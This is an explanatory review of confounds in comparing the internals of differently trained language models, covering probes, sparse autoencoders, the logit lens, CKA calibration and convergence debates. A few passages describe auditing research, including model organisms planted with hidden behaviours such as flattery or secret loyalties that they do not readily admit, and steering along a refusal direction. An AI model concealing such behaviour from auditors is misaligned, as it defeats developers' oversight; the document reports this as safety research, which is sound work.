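# Confounds in Comparing the Internals of Differently Trained Language Models

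## What is compared, and what "cleaner" can mean

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. Most of this work looks at one model at a time, but some of it compares models and concludes that one is "cleaner", or easier to read, than another. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) concluded in *The Expert Strikes Back* that mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks, are cleaner than dense models, which use all their parameters every time. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that larger models are cleaner than smaller ones within a family they had trained to be interpretable from the start. The meaning of "cleaner" depends on the tool used to examine the models.

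### The models

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. In one model that Herbst and colleagues studied, for example, the end of "glutamine" is a separate token, "amine". Vocabularies range from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred thousand, so the same sentence may be ten tokens for one model and fourteen for another.

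The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and Qwen2.5-72B has 80. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update brings in information from earlier tokens, and part processes only the current token's vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Most interpretability tools analyze the vectors along the way, which are called the model's activations.

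A model's internals are hard to read because a single neuron (a unit inside a layer) often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. When researchers call a model cleaner, they generally mean that it has less superposition, though none of the metrics below measures superposition directly.

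Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which may continue a question instead of answering it. Further training on requests and good replies turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as an assistant. Conversations are given to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, which uses fixed markers and special tokens to show where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Templates differ between model families, and a base model normally has none. Some models are trained by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model that may have a different architecture.

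### The tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built one for sentiment by averaging a model's activations over 50 positive reviews and over 50 negative ones, then subtracting the negative average from the positive. The difference is a direction, and the probe classifies a new review as positive if its activation lies far enough along that direction. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

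Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction while the model is writing and observes what changes. Armstrong and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there, which gives a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict at that point. nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in a post on GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. The method assumes that middle layers use roughly the same directions as the last layer, which holds better for some models than for others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023)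 reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a trained replacement. The more recent Jacobian lens also corrects for changes between layers. Someone using only the logit lens might well have called GPT-2 cleaner than GPT-Neo because the lens suited GPT-2 better.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list h, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the standard training loss:

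L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the active features, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers report the average number of active features per token as L0. For example, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) describes SAEs that expand an activation of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, with L0 set at six levels from about 50 to about 820. Each SAE is itself trained, and one model can have any number of them.

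Features come without labels, so automated explanation scoring uses language models to write the labels and then score them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) first records where each feature is active over 10 million tokens of text. An explainer model then writes a brief description based on 40 short snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. A scorer model is given the description and new snippets. In "detection", it picks out the snippets that should activate the feature; in "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones. In the older "simulation" method, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

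These scores need a baseline for comparison. Wang and colleagues used a version with 14 fresh snippets per feature, four chosen because they activate the feature and ten drawn at random. The score is the share of correct answers. Since a random snippet seldom activates a given feature, a scorer that always answered "none of them" would get about 10 out of 14, or 71%.

### Five meanings of "cleaner"

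In much of the SAE literature, "cleaner" means a higher explanation score, averaged over many features. In a related sense that doesn't depend on verbal explanations, one set of activations is cleaner than another if an SAE can reconstruct it equally well with fewer active features. Karvonen and colleagues regard this trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could in theory act as a lookup table, reconstructing everything perfectly but explaining nothing.

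Herbst and colleagues used another sense of "cleaner," in which a probe does well with very few neurons. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, and allowed each probe between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept sits in one place. Probes did better on mixture-of-experts models, and the gap was widest at one neuron. For each concept, they kept only the best layer, and in mixture-of-experts models the best sub-network too, so the result describes the cleanest spot a search can find in each model, and the typical neuron could still be far less clean.

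"Cleaner" can also mean that a model uses fewer components to do a task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are zero and tested them on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest components that can still do the task when every other component is frozen at its average value. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. However, sparsity lowers capability at a given model size. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and for three tasks they also checked the circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

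In the sense closest to safety work, a model is cleaner if an audit of it is more likely to succeed. Researchers test this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known odd behaviour that an investigator then tries to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not readily admit to. An AI agent questions the model, with or without extra tools, and then makes ten guesses; the audit succeeds if any guess is right. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretable" in much the same sense, to mean how well tools that read or change activations reveal a planted behaviour. A model can be clean in this sense because of how its makers planted the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned the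 behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

### Leading on one measure and trailing on another

The choice among the five meanings matters because they do not seem to track one underlying property. Armstrong and colleagues report two measures that rank a pair of small models in opposite orders. The sentiment probe is right 92% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 67% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 50% for guessing. Steering with each model's own refusal direction makes Qwen refuse 77% of harmless prompts and Llama 53%. The refusal figures come from different steering strengths, because the researchers used the weakest setting that made each model refuse at least half the time. Relative to the usual size of each model's activations, Qwen's setting was half of Llama's, so adjusting for strength would favour Qwen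 further.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split among slightly larger models. With SAE features as the steering directions, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 2, ahead of Gemma-2-9B at 0.142 and Gemma-2-2B at 0.133. On probes restricted to a few SAE features, it scored slightly below the best Gemma results. Across all 90 of their SAEs, the rank correlation between explanation score and steering score was about 0.30. This means that if two of these SAEs are picked at random, the one with the better explanations is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two measures are related, but only weakly, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

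The ranking of SAE designs can depend on the model they are trained on. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design separates concepts better than competing designs in Gemma-2-2B, although it reconstructs activations slightly worse. The advantage in separation was absent on one of the tests in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that the small model represents the test concepts too weakly for the test to work. They also argue against merging the metrics into a single number, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

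Good readings also do not guarantee a good audit. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool produces accurate evidence when tested alone but does not help the agent that uses it. Logit lens and SAE readings gave their agent little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### An example of a confound

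Suppose a researcher wants to know whether safety training makes a model's internals easier to read. The researcher reads the activations of an instruction-tuned model with a 250,000-token vocabulary on conversations in its chat template, and those of a base model with a 50,000-token vocabulary on plain web text. The instruction-tuned model scores higher. Safety training may be the reason, but many other things differ too, and any other difference that could produce the higher score by itself is a confound.

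Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and notes that one could add others, such as the prompt. In the example, all of these may differ, and so may the measuring instrument.

| What differs | How it could change the score |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, so a concept may sit at one position instead of several |
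| Vocabulary size | A lens ranks five times as many tokens, and more of them are words that a reader recognises |
| Chat template | Special tokens add positions that plain text lacks, and the last position may hold a marker instead of a word |
| Text | Requests and replies are more uniform than web pages |
| Instruction tuning in general | Learning to follow requests changes activations even where the lesson has nothing to do with safety |
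| Pretraining data | A concept that was common in one model's data may have a clearer direction there |
| Architecture and size | Depth, width and the use of sub-networks decide which layers correspond and how many neurons a search can choose from |
| Initial parameters | Two runs of the same recipe can put the same function in different places |
| Distillation | One model may have learned partly from a teacher's outputs |
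| The tool | Each model has its own SAE or probe, with its own training text, width, sparsity and layer |
| Strength of the behaviour | A model that shows a behaviour more often gives the tool more to find |

The researcher chooses the text, the template and, to some extent, the tool, and could rerun the comparison with better ones. The tokenizer, the architecture and the training history come with the models.

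Researchers disagree about how much these problems limit a comparison. Some hold that models share enough structure to be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues support this view, having transferred probes and steering directions between 11 models with most of the effect preserved, provided that the map between two models was fitted on suitable prompts. Others distrust the scores themselves. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of text, sample, explainer model and wording together shifts explanation scores more than the design of the SAE does. The most restrictive view is that a model should be compared only with a close relative, usually its direct ancestor, using methods such as the crosscoder (one SAE trained on two models at once). Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with such a reference model, but warn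 that many frontier models have no natural one.

The disagreement matters for safety because developers want to use interpretability to check models for hidden behaviour before releasing them. A developer may trust a model more because its internals look cleaner, when the difference may be due to its tokenizer.

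## The view that models share enough structure to be compared directly

If two models represent the same things similarly, differences in tokenizer or architecture matter less. A researcher could locate a concept in one model, find its counterpart in the other, and compare how easy the two are to read. This approach depends on evidence that separately trained networks end up with similar internals.

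### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known form of this view. It argues that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows cast by the same objects, and a network has to learn about the objects to predict the shadows well enough.

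Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, so two large networks that fit the same data should fit it in similar ways.

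They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Suppose the world is a series of distinct events, and every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from observations that do not. Once such a network is fully trained, the inner product of its vectors for two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

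log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If captions and pictures capture events fully, two captions occur together exactly as often as the events they describe, and so do the two pictures. A network trained on captions and one trained on pictures would therefore learn the same similarities between events. Real captions leave things out, and the proof does not cover next-token prediction, so it is only suggestive for language models. In line with the argument, Huh and colleagues found that language and vision models agreed more closely when the captions were more detailed.

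Huh and colleagues mainly measure the overlap of nearest neighbours. They give two models the same n items, list each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, and average the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items. The 0.16 is far above chance, though more than eight neighbours in ten still differ.

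*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but questions whether the models alone explain the convergence, because activations also depend on the input data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but rejects the idea that this structure reflects a deeper reality. Comparing two models requires only that they share the structure.

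### Pairing features by when they activate

To compare how two models handle a concept, a researcher needs to match their features one by one. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different models. They expected two SAEs to learn somewhat different features that were arranged in similar ways.

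They first ran the same text, 22,500 to 30,000 tokens in the main experiments, through both models. For each feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other whose activation rose and fell with it most closely from token to token. This matching works only if the models have the same tokenizer. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which one feature was also the match for other features. About 20% of pairs usually remained.

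Lan and colleagues then compared how the paired features are arranged in each model. Each feature has a direction in its model's activation space, given by the SAE's decoder. Because every model has its own axes, they used two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of variation in each model's set of features and averages the correlations between the best-matching combinations of those directions. RSA (representational similarity analysis) computes the distances between features within each model and correlates the two lists of distances. They shuffled the pairs to estimate the scores expected by chance.

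SVCCA between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, but still well above its chance level of less than 0.001. Some groups of related features matched especially well, such as 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, which had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. But country features in two Gemma models had an SVCCA of only 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, and that gap could be due to chance.

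These scores cover only the features that passed the filters, and they also depend on the SAEs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, yet they scored only 0.3, with 7% of pairs kept. Lan and colleagues compared them at a late layer, where scores are generally lower, and used SAEs of different widths and designs, so the low score may be weak evidence about how similar the models are.

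As a further check, the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights and compared them with SAEs on the real model. Similarity was very low, which suggests that the text alone does not produce the match. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The fair comparison is with the 2–4% that survived when they used their own briefly trained SAEs on real models, because the usual 20% comes from SAEs trained on far more text.

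### Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared two models with different architectures but the same tokenizer and training data, which removes two major confounds. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, the standard architecture, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. Mamba-130M is a state space model, which carries a running summary from token to token. Activations in both models have 768 dimensions, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

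The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer. For comparison, they repeated the search with fewer differences between the two setups each time.

| What they matched Pythia's features against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
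| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.20 |

A perfect match would score 1. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the score by 0.194, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. By this rough estimate, the architecture accounts for about a seventh of the shortfall and the SAEs for about three-fifths.

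The architecture's share may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers to search and so more chances of a good match. Searching in the other direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, gives an average of 0.74, slightly higher than between the two Pythia models. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger proportion of simple features, which are easier to match.

Features that respond to a single token often match almost perfectly, while those for broader themes mostly correlate between 0.3 and 0.8. A moderate correlation is hard to interpret because one model may lack the concept, or both may have it but respond most strongly to different examples. The researchers therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. This is a serious limit for safety work, since a concept such as deception is likely to be abstract. In models with 2.8 billion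 parameters, all the averages were higher (0.878, 0.847 and 0.792), but the gap between the last two had not narrowed.

The two models also share induction, an algorithm that continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", the model predicts B. In Transformers such as Pythia, one component records at B that A came before it, and a later component looks this up when A appears again. Mamba does much the same but stores the information one token later, just after B. Someone who examined only the activations at B could therefore find the mechanism in a Transformer but miss it in Mamba.

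### Linear CKA and its chance level

Many studies compare whole layers instead of individual features, often with a measure called linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). Let X hold one model's activations on n texts, with one row per text, and let Y hold the other model's activations on the same texts. After subtracting the mean from each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the texts identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. It is 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

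With a limited number of texts, even unrelated models have CKA scores well above 0. Suppose X and Y each have d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Dividing each matrix product by n − 1 leaves CKA unchanged and turns the products into tables of sample covariances.

The numerator then sums d² squared covariances between the two models. Each covariance is zero on average but differs slightly from zero in a finite sample, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The squares cannot cancel out, so the sum averages d²/(n − 1), or about d²/n.

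In the denominator, XᵀX/(n − 1) has d diagonal entries close to 1, which together contribute about d. Its other entries, roughly d² of them, are noise of the same kind as before and add about d²/n. The total is d + d²/n, or d(n + d)/n. The total for Y is the same, and so is the product of the two square roots. Therefore

CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d(n + d)/n) = d/(n + d)

With 1,000 texts, two unrelated data sets score about 0.5 if they have 1,000 dimensions and about 0.8 if they have 4,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the chance level depends on a smaller effective number of dimensions, and researchers have to measure it for each pair of models.

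This background makes a real relationship hard to see. By the same reasoning, two models with a true CKA of 0.25 (the value with unlimited texts) would score about 0.85 with 1,000 texts and 4,000 dimensions, barely more than an unrelated pair. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a CKA-based test can therefore accept two independent wide models as similar, while their expected nearest-neighbour overlap stays at chance.

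### The "Aristotelian" critique

Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA scores rise with size even if nothing else changes. Gröger and colleagues argue that this artefact produced much of the reported convergence.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400. The more noisy scores there are, the higher the best one tends to be. In simulations with random data, the best CKA score rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128, even though there was no real similarity to detect.

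Their remedy is to measure chance directly. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text in one model is matched with the wrong text in the other, and recompute the score. After at least 200 shuffles, they take the value τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. In the example above, τ is about 0.80, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, the true value. When the reported number is the best over many layers, they apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the best score again. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best still gave inflated results.

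Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models, with up to 204 model pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
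| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend largely disappears for the measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but remains for the one that compares neighbours. A version of CKA sensitive only to very small distances showed no similarity above chance for most pairs. The models match in which items are close together, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in the relations between things.

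The critique mainly weakens the claim that global similarity grows with capability. That trend mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 means some of it remains. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures. SAE comparisons like those of Lan and colleagues are less exposed to the width problem because they already use shuffled pairs as a baseline.

### The defenders' answer

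Defenders can point out that Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours, the measure that held up, for their main results. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the critique has a confound of its own. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The two kinds of measure could therefore give different results because of how they treat distances, not because one is local and the other global. To separate these explanations, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all n items into the tree with the shortest total link length, then counts the links that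 the two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was robust and generally grew with model capacity.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, and agreement weakened both locally and globally. Some of this weakening was inevitable. At their middle setting, a link whose length differs by 1% between the models counts for about 37% of a full match. At the strictest setting it counts for almost nothing, so separately trained networks could hardly pass.

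The tree is also partly local, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree. Agreement on the tree is evidence for some larger shared structure, but part of that agreement repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different objection, suggesting that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. Shuffling accounts for accidental matches but cannot rule out a trivial shared cause. For example, two models that both grouped captions by length would share many neighbours and pass calibration easily.

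These tests also compare language models with image or video models. Two language models may well have more in common with each other, but the evidence for this comes from studies like those of Lan and colleagues and of Wang, Ge and colleagues, and from the transfer of steering directions between Llama and Qwen models.

### Similarity and readability

Even complete agreement between two models would not show which is easier to read, because CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first. CKA also ignores properties that some tools depend on, such as whether a concept has a neuron to itself. If all the activations at one layer are rotated and the next layer's weights are adjusted to undo the rotation, the model's outputs stay the same and its CKA with the original is exactly 1. But a concept that had its own neuron may now be spread over thousands, and a probe limited to one neuron would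 do much worse.

Shared structure can make a comparison fairer. A researcher could compare explanation scores only on features paired across the two models, so that neither model benefits from having more features that are easy to explain. However, only a minority of features are paired, and whatever makes one model unsafe may be among the rest. Lan and colleagues could not tell whether an unpaired feature was absent from the other model or the SAE had missed it.

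Researchers have not settled how much structure models share, partly because they test it in different ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* sets out the criteria of four convergence studies, which all used pretrained models but differed in their measures, choice of layers and calibration. A more decisive experiment would train models from scratch, changing the tokenizer, data or architecture one at a time, with several random seeds for each version. Several seeds are needed because agreement within each training condition limits how often models from two conditions can agree, which the same paper proves for exact criteria. Researchers would also need to test whether matched features affect behaviour in the same way, for example by steering both models with them.

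If abstract and single-token features both match across architectures nearly as well as they do across seeds, direct comparison has a sound basis. If only the single-token features match that well, much of what the models share may come from having the same vocabulary.

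## The view that interpretability scores measure the tool as much as the model

Comparing two models through their features assumes that the features belong to the models, which sceptics doubt. An SAE is itself a trained network, another language model writes and grades the explanations of its features, and the text that goes through all of them has its own structure. A high score might therefore depend little on what the examined model has learned. To test this, sceptics remove what the score should measure and check whether the score falls.

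### Models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied SAEs to models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each. One was the "step-0" model, saved before any training. For two others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except that one of the two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

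They trained SAEs on the layers of every version, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama-3.1-70B write and score explanations of those features. Their main score, for fuzzing, was the chance of ranking a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, so the problem may grow with model size.

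A random network can score well because text is already sparse: any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few nonzero entries and each column of D is the direction for one entry. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The same entries of z are still active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can search for the columns of WD much as it would for those of D, and the features it finds will respond to the same words. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which may even help. Heap and colleagues found that word vectors and matched random noise both became easier to reconstruct from a few features after passing through a small random network. They leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

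A feature that responds only to the word "percent" is easy to explain in any model, so Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Training had changed the features, but the explanation score barely reflected this. When models are compared, one with many single-word features could therefore outscore one with more abstract features.

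### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the tool while leaving the model unchanged. They trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in the usual way and others with one part frozen or constrained. In some of these, the decoder's feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In others, the encoder stayed random, which largely fixes in advance when each feature activates. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

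The table shows results for one SAE design with about 160 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing uses the single best feature for each concept. Causal editing tests whether altering features can change one fact without changing others, such as making the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while it still outputs French as the language spoken there.

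| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanation scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one, where guessing would give 0.50.

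Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The best baseline differs from column to column, and none matches the trained SAE in every column. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds each.

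The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If d₀ is a direction's random starting point and f is the direction of a real concept, perpendicular to d₀, then the vector 0.8d₀ + 0.6f has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, yet its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn much about real concepts. The two fully frozen versions are better evidence for the sceptics, though they lose more performance.

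Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each design explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts, and a concept that matters for safety may well be rare in ordinary text.

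### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's features depend partly on chance, even with nothing frozen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

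Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, where each SAE had about 33,000 features, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and grew with longer training. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty.

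Some of the unshared features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A researcher who finds such a feature in one model but not in another might have found the reverse with a different seed.

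Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, though Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller SAEs and compared only decoders. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% remained unstable after training on up to 10 billion tokens.

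Reconstruction depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable ones barely affected it, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features were also less arbitrary than they looked, because in GPT-2 the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features closely approximated the space spanned by another's. This can happen when a model uses a plane for a group of related concepts. Two SAEs can describe that plane with different pairs of axes, so none of their features match although both have found the same plane. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data, but do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

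Average scores vary much less across seeds than the list of features does. For the fully trained SAEs in the table, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.001 for explained variance, 0.026 for probing and 0.049 for causal editing. Seed dependence is therefore a bigger problem for claims about particular features than for claims about average scores, which can still hold if the difference between the models is large enough.

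### Circuits and tied scores

The problem also arises in circuit analysis. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs and studied their circuits. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. To see whether the two used the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), they listed the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

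The overlap was 0.666, mostly because of how the software broke ties, so it is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. Many heads had exactly the same score, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to select the same positions in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave 0.006, about what two random lists would share.

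Claims about circuit size held up better. The researchers ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. The order changed for one kind of circuit when they lowered the allowed performance loss below 0.08. A claim that one model has smaller circuits than another therefore needs to specify how much performance the circuits must preserve.

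### Whether a high score is useful

A score that partly reflects the tool could still be useful if it predicted what researchers can do with the features. Wang and colleagues found a weak link between explanation scores and steering, but it depended on the SAE's settings. The rank correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the negative value could easily be due to chance.

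They also tried steering only with features that strongly change the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, and it changed the order of the models:

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| Features chosen by an earlier method | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| Features chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.289 | 0.399 |

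Gemma-2-9B is slightly easier to steer than Gemma-2-2B in the first two rows and harder in the third. Qwen leads in all three, so its advantage is less likely to come from the choice of features.

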